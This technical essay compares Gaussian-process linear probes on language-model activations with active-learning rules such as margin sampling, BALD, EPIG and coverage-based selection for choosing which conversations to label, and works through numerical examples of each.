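The score is positive exactly when w·x + b is positive, so each draw has the decision boundary of an ordinary linear probe. After labelling, the weights are still jointly Gaussian, with a closed-form mean and covariance. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) uses a linear-kernel process of this type on language-model representations and interprets it as a prior belief that the unknown function is linear in the representation. Anyone who trains a linear probe makes the same assumption.

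The equivalence also shows that the Gaussian process's average weight vector is confined to the span of the labelled activations, as an ordinary linear probe's is. For Llama-3.1-8B, twenty labels narrow the distribution of the weights in at most twenty of the 4,097 directions and leave it unchanged in the rest. A query that points mostly into those remaining directions therefore gets a high latent variance, which signals that the probe's score for it is mostly guesswork.

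### One label, worked through

Take e = 0.1 and s = 5 again, and suppose that one example has received a positive label. For a query at cosine c to it, the vector k has the single entry 2.40c. The first process was measured at 1.54, which is 5.04 above its prior mean, with noise variance 0.18. Its mean at the query rises by

2.40c / (2.40 + 0.18) × 5.04 = 4.69c,

and its variance falls from 2.40 to 2.40 − 2.23c². The second process was measured exactly at its prior mean, so its mean stays put. Its variance still falls, to 2.40 − 1.20c². The score f is the difference between the two processes, so its mean is 4.69c and its latent variance is 4.80 − 3.43c².

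If the label had been negative, the two processes would have been swapped, so the mean would be −4.69c and the latent variance would be the same. The judged probability in the table is the average of g over the distribution, which is the probe's best single estimate of the probability of a positive label.

| Cosine c | Mean of f after a positive | Mean of f after a negative | Latent variance after either | Judged probability after a positive | Judged probability after a negative |
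|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | −2.35 | 3.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | −3.75 | 2.60 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.69 | −4.69 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The reduction in variance depends on the square of the cosine, so a label reduces uncertainty mainly for close neighbours. It removes 18% of the latent variance at a cosine of 0.5, and more than half only above 0.84. The judged probability changes much faster. One positive label at a cosine of 0.5 raises it from 0.50 to 0.81, even though most of the variance remains.

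This could be a problem for language models, whose activations often share a large common component that gives even unrelated texts a high cosine similarity. If every conversation in the pool had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first labelled one, a single positive label would put the whole pool at 0.94. Subtracting the pool's average activation before computing the kernel is a precaution that takes little compute and no labels.

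The last row of the table shows a further departure from the Beta distribution. The label was meant to turn Beta(0.1, 0.1) into Beta(5.1, 0.1) at the labelled point, for which the matched latent variance is 0.18 + 2.40 = 2.58. The Gaussian process gives 1.37, because it combines each pseudo-observation with the prior instead of replacing the prior with it. In particular, a pseudo-observation equal to the prior mean halves the variance of the second process. The resulting distribution is therefore narrower than the Beta update on which the probe is based. Similarly, Milios and colleagues found that their method gave narrower distributions than conventional Gaussian-process classification, although its probabilities were still well calibrated, meaning that they agreed with the observed frequencies.

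We can't rely on that result with only twenty labels. The smallest of the nine datasets in the experiments had 10,980 training examples, and none had more than 54 input dimensions.

### Episteme, alea and the effect of a second label

Besides the judged probability, Wang and colleagues define two measures of uncertainty for each query.

- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so a high episteme means that g is confined to a narrow range.
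- Alea is the average entropy of the label itself, that is, the average of −g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g). It is 0 when every plausible classifier is certain of its answer, and log 2, or 0.69, when all of them give one half.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, they replace episteme with the negative of the latent variance, which is faster to compute. They justify this by proving that the entropy of g is always below the entropy of f, which depends only on the latent variance. A low latent variance therefore guarantees a high episteme, but a high latent variance does not guarantee a low one, and in practice the two measures can rank examples differently.

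A second label at the same activation is enough to show this. The values below come from the formulas above with e = 0.1 and s = 5.

| Labels at the same activation | Judged probability | Latent variance | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.80 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| One positive | 0.98 | 1.37 | 3.15 | 0.08 |
| Two positives | 0.99 | 0.89 | 3.53 | 0.06 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

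Two contradictory labels leave less latent variance than two that agree. A positive label constrains f₊ tightly and f₋ only loosely, and a negative label does the reverse, so one of each constrains both tightly. The activation with contradictory labels is therefore the best understood of the four by latent variance, but by episteme it is much less well understood than an activation with a single label. Episteme is high whenever the distribution of g is concentrated near 0 or 1, so it measures both how clear-cut the answer is and how much evidence supports it.

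Latent variance is therefore closer to epistemic uncertainty as defined above. A rule that selects activations with high latent variance would treat the contradictory activation as needing no more labels. That is right if the concept really is fuzzy there, but wrong if one of the two labels was a mistake. A higher strength s makes such a mistake more harmful. At s = 5, the two contradictory labels count as five positives and five negatives, which is good evidence for a fifty-fifty case, and the latent variance is 0.31. At s = 1, it would be 0.84. For a concept like deception, where careful labellers make errors, a lower strength seems safer.

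Wang and colleagues give an example using photographs and CoCa, a model trained on images and captions. With no labels, the judged probability that a photograph of a rabbit was positive was 0.5 and its alea was 0.44, as in the first row of the table. One positive label on another rabbit raised the judged probability to 0.96 and lowered alea to 0.12. The formulas reproduce both values for a cosine of about 0.89. A negative label on a dog then lowered the judged probability to 0.60 and raised alea to 0.56. The episteme values printed with this example are less reliable. The paper gives 0.88 after the first label, but its formula gives about 2.5 for the same cosine, e and s.

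The rabbit example also shows that alea can rise even when the concept is clear. A rabbit is plainly not a dog, but CoCa's activations for the two animals are close together, so their labels seemed to conflict under this kernel. A high alea can mean that people would disagree about the example, that the activations don't separate it from its neighbours, or that a labeller made a mistake. Asking several people to label the same example would help to distinguish these causes. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) argues that, when the underlying network is frozen, estimating aleatory uncertainty requires training on the disagreements between annotators.

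### Tests on images

The main experiments used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. The floor, wall and object each have one of ten colours, and the images also vary across eight object sizes, four object shapes and fifteen orientations. Wang and colleagues grouped the colours into warm and cool, and the sizes into small and large. They trained one network to recognise combinations of colour, size and shape, a second to recognise only size and shape, and a third to recognise only colour. They then probed each network for all of these concepts.

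Colours were the easier concepts, needing only about ten labels. All the probes detected colour well in the second network, even though its training labels ignored colour, because the network had to use colour to tell the object from the background. Probes for shape and size did poorly on the third network, which had no such reason to represent them.

The Gaussian-process probe did no better here than an ordinary linear probe, which is unsurprising because its mean is a linear probe built from the same activations. Its advantage appeared when the labels were noisy. Wang and colleagues randomly changed some positive labels for the colour concepts to negative, so that a truly positive example kept its label with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A good probe should give such examples a judged probability close to the probability that they kept their label.

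Wang and colleagues compared the Gaussian-process probe with a bootstrap ensemble, the obvious way to get a distribution over classifiers from ordinary linear probes. They trained 100 logistic-regression probes, each on a new training set drawn with replacement from the labelled examples. Each new set was the same size as the original, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. With 20 labels, each new set contains about 13 different examples on average. They then measured how much the probes agreed.

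The Gaussian-process probe's judged probabilities correlated more strongly with the true ones than the ensemble's did at every number of labels. When half of the positive labels had been changed, most of the Gaussian-process probe's judged probabilities were close to 0.5 once it had enough labels. With eight or more labels, about half of the ensemble's were between 0.8 and 1 and the other half between 0 and 0.2. These average to about the right value, but individually they don't indicate that the labels are noisy.

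This is probably because the activations have many dimensions, which let each member of the ensemble fit the noise and give confident answers. The members also share most of their training examples, so they tend to fit the same noise and agree. Heavier regularisation would make their probabilities less extreme, but Wang and colleagues did not examine how much this would narrow the gap.

The ensemble's estimated uncertainty was also lower with two labels than with more, when it should have been higher. With two examples, half of the resampled training sets contain the same example twice, so the ensemble has very few distinct probes whose predictions can differ.

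The ensemble's second weakness is that its members can nearly agree about an example unlike anything in the training set. Each member's weights lie in the span of the labelled activations, so when a query is perpendicular to all of those activations, w·x is zero for every member and their predictions differ only through the constant b. The Gaussian-process probe gives such a query close to its maximum latent variance. This difference may matter more for choosing examples to label than how the two methods handle noise.

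The noise experiment also shows why AUROC alone is a poor test of these probabilities. When only a quarter of the positive labels remained, the Gaussian-process probe still had an AUROC close to 1, because it ranked the true positives above the negatives. But its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only about one half, because it correctly gave most true positives a probability below 0.5.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

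Wang and colleagues then tested whether latent variance can identify inputs unlike the labelled ones. On 3D Shapes, they mixed 1,024 ordinary images with 1,024 images of random pixels and ranked them by latent variance. They repeated the test on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with probes for ten pairs of animal groups, such as dogs and snakes. For each pair, they used 128 photographs of the animals and 128 noise images. The activations came from CoCa and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

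The comparison included the bootstrap ensemble, an ordinary linear probe's highest class probability, the distance to the nearest labelled activations, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the class means while accounting for how the activations vary together. On every task, latent variance was either the best method or about as good as the best. *GPax*, the Google Research code library released with the probe, returns latent variance as its score for this purpose.

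Random pixels are about the easiest outliers to detect. The equivalent for a language model would be a string of random characters, which can be found without a probe. A developer monitoring chatbot conversations would want the probe to give high latent variance to, for example, the first medical conversation in a pool of coding questions. It is an open question whether the cosine kernel does this, because both kinds of conversation are fluent text and may have similar activations.

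Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might not choose useful examples to label. Latent variance measures how uncertain the probe is about a single example, and a bizarre conversation can have high latent variance even if its label would reveal nothing about other conversations. Wang and colleagues did not test their measures for choosing examples to label.

### Bayesian probes on language models

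Nobody seems to have published a Gaussian-process probe for a concept in a language model, although several papers from 2024 to 2026 use parts of the idea.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, built a distribution over linear probes for Llama-2 and Gemma models. For each of sixteen concepts, such as birds or towns, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. The researchers drew 1,000 of each with replacement, trained a logistic-regression probe, repeated this 1,000 times, and fitted a Gaussian to the resulting weight vectors. They wanted more robust directions for steering the model's output, so they did not use the spread to report uncertainty about individual examples. With twenty labels in total, the same method would amount to a bootstrap ensemble, with the weaknesses described above. The Gaussian also treats the entries of the weight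 vector as independent. The variance of a score depends on how the weights vary together, so assuming independence would be a problem when choosing examples to label.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) used Bayesian linear regression to predict whether a language model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. This method places a Gaussian distribution on the weights, much as the Gaussian-process probe does. For each layer, the paper fitted two regressions that predicted the layer's activations from those of the layer below, one using questions the model had answered correctly and one using questions it had got wrong. A final linear model took as input how well each regression explained a new set of activations.

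On three of the four language models tested, this method predicted correctness significantly better than the probability the language model gave its own answer. But feeding the raw activations to the same final linear model did almost as well. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.650 for the model's own probability, 0.829 for the raw activations and 0.829 for the best Bayesian version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three figures were 0.809, 0.811 and 0.812. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using activations rather than from the Bayesian treatment. However, the regressions were trained on 99,842 questions, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty about the weights, so the result is weak evidence about what a Bayesian probe would add with forty labels.

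Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, applied a linear-Gaussian model to the activations of three language models doing two-digit arithmetic. The arithmetic problems supplied the labels, and the researchers excluded any value that occurred in fewer than 30 problems. They averaged over all possible weights to decide which geometric shape, such as a circle or a helix, best describes how the models represent a number. A Gaussian-process probe would use the same mathematics to decide how far to trust a prediction.

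An experiment in *SIKA-GP* (2026) may be the closest to a Gaussian-process probe on text. It attaches a Gaussian-process layer to the final activations of a transformer. The task is to sort users' requests into 150 intents and to recognise requests that fit none of them. Those requests are a more realistic test than random noise because they are ordinary sentences too. But the method is designed to make Gaussian processes fast enough for large training sets, and speed is not a concern with a few hundred labels.

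*Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (2025) has already combined a Gaussian-process classifier with active labelling, for software that aligns three-dimensional scans. The classifier takes a neural network's embeddings as input and attributes the software's uncertainty to sensor noise, a poor initial position or too little overlap between the scans. The method then picks uncertain but varied scans from an unlabelled pool for a person to label, and retrains the classifier. This is essentially the loop that Wang and colleagues proposed as future work, but applied to three concepts and a network much smaller than a language model.

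## Which rules use the probe's own uncertainty?

A Gaussian-process probe gives every example in the pool a latent mean and a latent variance. A selection rule turns these two numbers into one score, and the example with the highest score gets the next label. Researchers have proposed several rules, which don't all pick the same example from the four candidates below.

| Candidate | Latent mean | Latent variance | Judged probability | Middle two-thirds of classifiers |
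|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.97 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The last column gives the probabilities one standard deviation above and below the mean. A and B have the same judged probability, but A's uncertainty is nearly all aleatory, while much of B's is epistemic. A good rule should choose B over A, because B's label would count against a large share of the plausible classifiers, while A's would be nearly random and reveal little about which classifier is right.

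### Margin and entropy sampling

The oldest rules use only the predicted probability p. Xia and colleagues list three of them:

- Least confidence picks the example with the smallest max(p, 1 − p).
- Margin sampling picks the smallest gap between the two class probabilities, |2p − 1|.
- Entropy sampling picks the largest h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Least confidence, margin and entropy can rank examples differently when there are three or more classes, but they give the same ranking for a yes-or-no concept. Let q = max(p, 1 − p), which lies between ½ and 1. Least confidence ranks examples by increasing q. The margin is 2q − 1, which rises with q, so ranking by smallest margin gives the same order. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the entropy unchanged, so h(p) = h(q). The derivative of h at q is log((1 − q)/q), which is negative above ½, so entropy falls as q rises and ranking by highest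 entropy also gives the same order. For an ordinary linear probe, q depends only on |w·x + b| and rises with it, so all three rules pick the example closest to the decision boundary.

Margin sampling therefore ranks A and B joint first, C third and D last. It can also waste labels on ambiguous examples. If an activation has received one positive and one negative label, its judged probability is 0.50, so a near-duplicate of it in the pool would rank first, even though labeling that near-duplicate would add little information.

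Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) proved in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* that when labels are much scarcer than dimensions, margin sampling can train a worse logistic-regression classifier than random sampling. In their setting, the label depends on only one direction, every other direction is Gaussian noise, and many examples lie near the true boundary. The result holds even when the examples are chosen using the true boundary, so a poor early probe can't be the whole explanation.

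Margin sampling can hurt a mean-difference probe because examples near the boundary contain little of the true direction and as much noise as any others. Suppose the n labelled examples lie at an average distance m from the true boundary, and each of the other d − 1 directions contributes noise with variance 1. Half the mean difference then has length m along the true direction and about √((d − 1)/n) across the noise directions. With d = 1,001 and n = 100, the noise part has length 3.16. If random sampling gives m = 2, the probe classifies a new example at distance 2 correctly with probability Φ(2 × 2/3.16) = 0.90, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If margin sampling lowers m to 0.2, the probability falls to Φ(0.2 × 2/3.16) = 0.55.

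Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they have fewer than 4,095 effective noise directions, and the damage may be smaller. Țifrea and colleagues conjecture that regularised classifiers are affected in the same way, and their experiments with L1 and L2 penalties support this.

### Disagreement among a committee of probes

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, trains several classifiers that all fit the labels and picks the example on which their votes are most evenly split. If the committee is a large sample from the Gaussian-process probe, the share voting yes is Φ(mean/√variance). This is 0.50 for both A and B, 0.92 for C and more than 0.999 for D, so A and B are tied again. A vote records only whether each probability is above or below one half, and Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for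 Classification and Preference Learning*, attribute the rule's poor results on noisy data to this.

Comparing the members' probabilities instead of their votes fixes this. One such rule scores each example by the variance of those probabilities. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) presents it alongside entropy sampling. The variance is 0.025 for A, 0.104 for B, 0.033 for C and 0.001 for D, so B ranks first and A drops to third.

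The committee's members still have to disagree where the labels leave the answer uncertain. A bootstrap ensemble of linear probes often fails at this, because its members nearly agree about activations perpendicular to the labelled ones. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of an activation to zero, is another way to get a committee from one probe. Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) estimate uncertainty this way for linear classifiers on frozen image features in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*.

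Dropout should avoid the ensemble's problem with perpendicular activations. The score w·x can be zero because many positive and negative terms cancel, and removing random terms breaks the cancellation, so the predictions spread out. However, this spread depends on the sizes of the weights and activation entries, and it won't necessarily shrink as labels accumulate.

### Largest latent variance

A simpler rule for a Gaussian-process probe is to label the example with the largest latent variance. If each label were a numerical measurement of the score with the same Gaussian noise everywhere, it would provide

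½ log(1 + latent variance / noise variance)

units of information about the function. The example with the largest variance would then be the most informative one.

Unlike such a measurement, a yes-or-no label gives information that depends on the mean as well as the variance. The rule ranks the candidates B, C, D, A. It puts D ahead of A because D has twice the variance, but D's label has a 97% chance of being positive, so it would provide almost no information. D's score could be 3 or 5, and the label would very likely be positive either way.

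### Information about the classifier: BALD

Houlsby and colleagues' rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), scores an example by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the classifier. Computing this directly requires refitting the probe once for each possible label of each candidate. With two possible labels, a pool of 100,000 examples would need 200,000 refits. For a general Gaussian process, the calculation is not well defined because the functions have infinitely many parameters.

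Mutual information is symmetric, so what the label reveals about the classifier equals what the classifier would reveal about the label. With y for the label and f for the classifier's score function,

BALD(x) = H(y) − average over f of H(y given f),

where H is entropy. Both terms now concern a single yes-or-no label. The first is the entropy of the judged probability. The second is the label entropy that would remain if the classifier were known, which is exactly what Wang and colleagues call alea. Their probe therefore already produces everything BALD needs.

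The next table gives every score so far for the four candidates, in natural-log units for the entropies.

| Candidate | Entropy of judged probability | Minority share of votes | Variance of probabilities | Latent variance | Alea | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.104 | 4.5 | 0.448 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.477 | 0.08 | 0.033 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.10 |
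| D | 0.128 | 0.00 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.01 |
| Ranking | A = B, C, D | A = B, C, D | B, C, A, D | B, C, D, A | – | B, C, A, D |

B's BALD score is almost five times A's, though margin sampling ranks them equally. C's BALD score is twice A's, even though the probe already gives C a high probability of yes.

The average in the second term has no exact formula, but Houlsby and colleagues found an accurate approximation for classifiers that use Φ in place of the logistic function. For latent mean μ and variance σ², with a = (π log 2)/2 ≈ 1.09,

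BALD ≈ h₂(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − √(a/(σ² + a)) exp(−μ²/(2(σ² + a))),

where h₂ is the entropy in bits. To use it with a logistic probe, one can multiply the mean by 0.627 and the variance by 0.393 beforehand, then multiply the result by 0.693 to return to natural-log units. This gives 0.055, 0.265, 0.115 and 0.014 for the four candidates, close to the exact values and in the same order. It takes a handful of operations per example, so scoring a large pool is almost free once the means and variances are known.

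BALD assumes that the probe is refitted after each label. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that deep-learning applications usually take the several top-scoring examples at once, which amounts to scoring a batch by the sum of its examples' separate scores. This counts the information in two near-identical conversations twice, although the second label would reveal little after the first. Refitting a probe takes milliseconds, so this matters only when labellers need a batch to work on.

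Houlsby and colleagues also found that BALD chose its first few examples poorly on some datasets. They suspected that their fixed kernel settings made the model overfit when data were scarce, and suggested choosing the first few examples at random.

### Why these rules pick out oddities

With the cosine kernel, none of the rules so far can choose the first example. Every activation starts with a latent mean of 0 and the same latent variance (4.80 at the settings Wang and colleagues used), so every example in the pool gets the same score.

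If the first label is positive, all the rules choose as their second example the one whose activation is closest to perpendicular to the first. A perpendicular example keeps its starting mean and variance, so its judged probability is one half, the votes on it split evenly, and its latent variance and BALD score are at their highest. In a pool of chatbot conversations, the chosen example might be a pasted log file, a block of encoded text or a conversation in a language nobody else used.

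The main objection to choosing high-variance examples is that they may just be unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues use latent variance to detect such inputs, so on their mixture of ordinary and random-pixel images, a rule that labels the highest-variance examples would label the random-pixel images first. BALD also takes the mean into account, but this doesn't help, because an unfamiliar input has a mean near zero as well as a high variance.

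Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, trace the problem to BALD's score, which depends on the candidate and the classifier but not on the inputs the classifier will be used on. In their example of a Gaussian process on a line, the score keeps rising with distance from the data. A larger pool contains more extreme examples, so enlarging the pool can make the trained classifier worse, even if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

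In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) construct a sequence of measurements that provides unlimited information about a Gaussian process while the information about a chosen interval shrinks to zero. They add that learning about the parameters of a linear model usually does improve predictions everywhere, so linear probes might seem to avoid this problem.

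It doesn't protect them when dimensions far outnumber labels. Suppose the pool contains fifty unusual conversations whose activations have cosine similarity 0 with each other and with those of every conversation the monitor will see. Each label provides 0.25 units of information about the classifier, the maximum BALD score at these settings, so the fifty together provide 12.5. But these labels don't change the predictions for the monitored conversations at all. An activation space with 4,096 dimensions has room for thousands of such directions.

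Some outliers are harmful because the model can't learn from them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that active-learning methods for models that answer questions about images kept choosing groups of questions the models failed to learn, such as questions about text in the image or ones that required outside knowledge. A probe could have the same trouble with conversations whose label depends on something the activations don't represent. Labeling more of these conversations would leave the probe as uncertain as before, so a rule based on uncertainty could keep choosing them.

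However, an unusual example may be worth labeling. The first conversation showing a new kind of misuse will also look unfamiliar, and instruction-following probes improved a lot with labels on kinds of failure missing from their training data. Latent variance can't distinguish such a conversation from a pasted log file. Deleting outliers before selection is risky because it could remove useful examples. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that a candidate can be rare among the inputs of interest and still share features with them that make its label informative.

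### Information about the monitored inputs: EPIG

Their remedy is to score an example by what its label would reveal about the labels of the inputs the classifier will face. The rule is called expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. David MacKay proposed essentially the same quantity in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain. If x* is a random input of interest, called a target input, and y* is its unknown label,

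EPIG(x) = average over x* of Σ p(y, y*) log[ p(y, y*) / (p(y) p(y*)) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. It is zero for a target if the two labels are independent, and large if knowing one would settle the other.

Computing EPIG requires the correlation between each candidate's score and the target's, in addition to a latent mean and variance. Suppose the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. A, C and D each have a correlation of 0.8 with it, and B is an unusual example with a correlation of only 0.1.

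| Candidate | Correlation with target | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0087 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.0158 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |

The ranking is now C, A, D, B, so BALD's first choice comes last. If B also had a correlation of 0.8, its EPIG would be 0.035 and it would rank first again. EPIG discounts only the variance that is unrelated to the target inputs.

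This calculation is fast for a probe. We can draw perhaps 1,000 classifiers from the Gaussian process and compute the probability each one gives that each candidate and each target is positive. The probability that a candidate and a target are both positive is the average, over the classifiers, of the product of their two probabilities. We get the probabilities of the other three combinations by subtraction from the judged probabilities. One matrix product covers every pair. For 100,000 candidates and 200 targets, it requires about 20 billion multiplications, which take a few seconds on a laptop.

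*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG reduces to the expected fall in entropy at the targets in Gaussian-process regression, where the variance after a measurement doesn't depend on the result. Applying this shortcut to a probe would mean choosing the example that most reduces the targets' latent variance. Like the latent-variance rule, it would ignore the mean and overrate examples such as D.

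EPIG can also choose the first example. Before any labels arrive, the probe's predictions have the same mean and variance for every activation, so the score depends only on the cosines between a candidate and the targets, and it grows roughly with their squares. EPIG therefore first chooses an activation that lies along the main direction in which the targets vary. This avoids unusual examples, but that direction may reflect something unrelated to the concept, such as text length or language, because the probe has no labels yet to show which directions matter.

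EPIG requires an unlabeled sample of the inputs that the probe will monitor. If the pool is itself a sample of real traffic, a random subset of it is enough. If privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' conversations, the developer can still use the stored activations as targets and label public or synthetic conversations instead. This works only if the public conversations correlate with the private ones, but the developer could tell from the scores when they don't.

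Sometimes the pool contains the right kinds of positives and negatives in the wrong proportions. Bickford Smith and colleagues then sample targets from the pool with weights. If a share r of the monitored inputs should count as positive, a pool example with judged probability g gets the weight

r × g/ḡ + (1 − r) × (1 − g)/(1 − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average judged probability in the pool. With r = 0.5 and ḡ = 0.02, an example with g = 0.9 gets a weight of 22.6 and one with g = 0.01 gets 0.8. The weights come from the probe being trained, so with ten labels they may be badly wrong.

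EPIG is harder to use when monitoring for rare dangers. If one conversation in 10,000 contains misconduct, a random sample of 1,000 targets has a 90% chance of containing none. EPIG would then choose examples whose labels improve the probe's predictions on ordinary conversations, although the developer cares most about misconduct. A developer can add suspected or synthetic cases to the target sample, but must then decide in advance what the misconduct will look like.

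EPIG also relies on the probe's own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected log loss on the target inputs after adding the new label, but this expectation uses the probe's current distribution over classifiers. If the kernel assigns high similarity to unrelated conversations, EPIG will overstate how much labelling one reduces uncertainty about the other.

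### Why ten labels give a logistic probe poor uncertainty

Most people train logistic regression instead of a Gaussian-process probe and use its probabilities for margin sampling. With ten labels the classes are nearly always perfectly separable, so the strength of the L2 penalty, λ, largely determines how confident the probe is. In the simplest case, with one positive activation at 1, one negative at −1 and no intercept, the fitted probability for the positive example is 0.97 with λ = 0.01, 0.84 with λ = 0.1 and 0.60 with λ = 1. These differences come entirely from the penalty, since the labeled examples are the same in all three cases.

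Changing λ can change how margin sampling ranks the pool, because the penalty affects the direction of the weight vector as well as its length. A change in length alone would leave the ranking the same. The direction changes because each example's contribution to the weight vector depends on the gap between its label and its predicted probability, and the penalty changes these gaps. Under a heavy penalty, all the predictions are near one half, so with balanced classes every example counts equally and the probe becomes a mean-difference probe. Under a light penalty, only the examples closest to the boundary have a noticeable gap, and the probe approaches the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin.

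Changing the penalty can reverse a ranking, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the positives are (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the negatives are (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). A heavy penalty gives weights in the direction (1, 2), and a very light one gives (1, 0). Suppose also that there are two unlabelled candidates, (2, −1) and (1, 2). Under the heavy penalty, their scores are proportional to 0 and 5, so margin sampling chooses (2, −1) first. Under the light penalty, their scores are proportional to 2 and 1, so it chooses (1, 2) first.

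A common way to add uncertainty to a fitted classifier is the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on the fitted values. With the penalty λ‖w‖², and leaving out the constant b, the latent variance of an activation x is

xᵀ(F + 2λI)⁻¹x, where F = Σᵢ p(xᵢ)(1 − p(xᵢ)) xᵢxᵢᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. In directions that no labelled activation covers, F contributes nothing and the variance is ‖x‖²/2λ. A tenfold lighter penalty makes it ten times larger, and the longest activations come first in the ranking. The cosine kernel avoids this dependence on length, but its prior settings still determine how large the variance is.

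The Gaussian can also have the wrong shape. In the two-label example with λ = 0.01, the fitted weight is 3.36 and the approximation gives it a variance of 11.8. This implies a 16% chance that the weight is negative, which would mean the probe points the wrong way. Integrating the exact distribution gives about 2%. When a few labels separate the classes perfectly, they nearly rule out negative weights but barely limit large positive ones, and a symmetric Gaussian can't represent that asymmetry.

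A similar failure may explain a result in larger models. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a fine-tuned vision-language model, with active learning that started from ten labels. The Laplace version was the only Bayesian method whose probability forecasts were no better than those of ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature, which F represents in the formula above.

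Ten labels are too few to tune λ reliably, but ranking the pool at two values of λ a factor of ten apart shows how much it matters. If the top-ranked examples differ, the selection depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

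## Which rules use the layout of the activations?

A developer can compute activations for the whole pool before anyone has read a conversation, so rules based on their positions can choose the first examples to label. A probe's uncertainty is unavailable until some examples are labeled, and with ten labels it still depends heavily on the probe's penalty. Rules based on position assume that examples with nearby activations usually share a label, which is often true for photographs of animals but much less certain for conversations.

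### Four rules for an unlabelled pool

Greedy k-centres repeatedly labels the pool example that is farthest from its nearest labelled example. It aims for a small covering radius, which is the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest labelled one. The radius it achieves is at most twice the smallest possible. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) brought this rule into deep active learning, where it is called CoreSet.

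*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) proposes TypiClust, a rule that chooses typical examples instead. An example's typicality is 1 divided by its average distance to its K nearest neighbours, with K = 20 in the paper's experiments. When L examples already have labels, the rule chooses B new ones in three steps.

1. Group the pool into L + B clusters. One method is k-means, which places examples so as to minimise their squared distances to their cluster's average, called its centroid.
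2. Discard every cluster that already contains a labelled example.
3. Take the most typical example from each of the B largest clusters that remain.

*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProbCover. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around every example, labels the example whose ball contains the most uncovered examples, marks those as covered, and repeats. This greedy choice covers at least 63% as much of the pool as the best possible set of the same size. Greedy k-centres instead covers every example and tries to make the balls as small as possible.

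Nearest-to-centroid choice runs k-means with as many clusters as there are examples to label, then selects the example closest to each centroid. Gupte and colleagues used it to choose the first batch on four image datasets, with one label per class on average. Accuracy was 22 to 26 points higher than with a random first batch. When they drew all later batches at random, the advantage disappeared by the sixteenth batch.

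Choosing the first examples carefully should help a yes-or-no probe less than a classifier with many classes. Labelling 100 random examples from 100 equally common classes leaves about 37 classes without any labelled examples, and the classifier can't learn to recognise those classes. With ten random examples of a balanced yes-or-no concept, the chance of missing one of the two classes is only 0.2%.

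### An example with eleven points

Suppose the pool has two dense clusters and an outlier in two dimensions. The left cluster has a point at (−5, 0) and four more at distance 1 from it, one each to the left, right, above and below. The right cluster has the same arrangement around (5, 0). The outlier is at (5, 12).

The table also includes greedy k-medoids, which Equilbey (2026) tested in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* This rule adds the point that most reduces the average distance from each pool point to its nearest labelled point.

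| Rule | First two labels | Third label |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy k-centres, started at (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) and the outlier | (6, 0) |
| TypiClust, K = 4 | (−5, 0) and (5, 0) | the outlier |
| ProbCover, radius 1.5 | (−5, 0) and (5, 0) | the outlier |
| ProbCover, radius 10 | (−4, 0) or (4, 0), then the outlier | any, since all are covered |
| Nearest to centroid, two clusters | (−5, 0) and (5, 1) | – |
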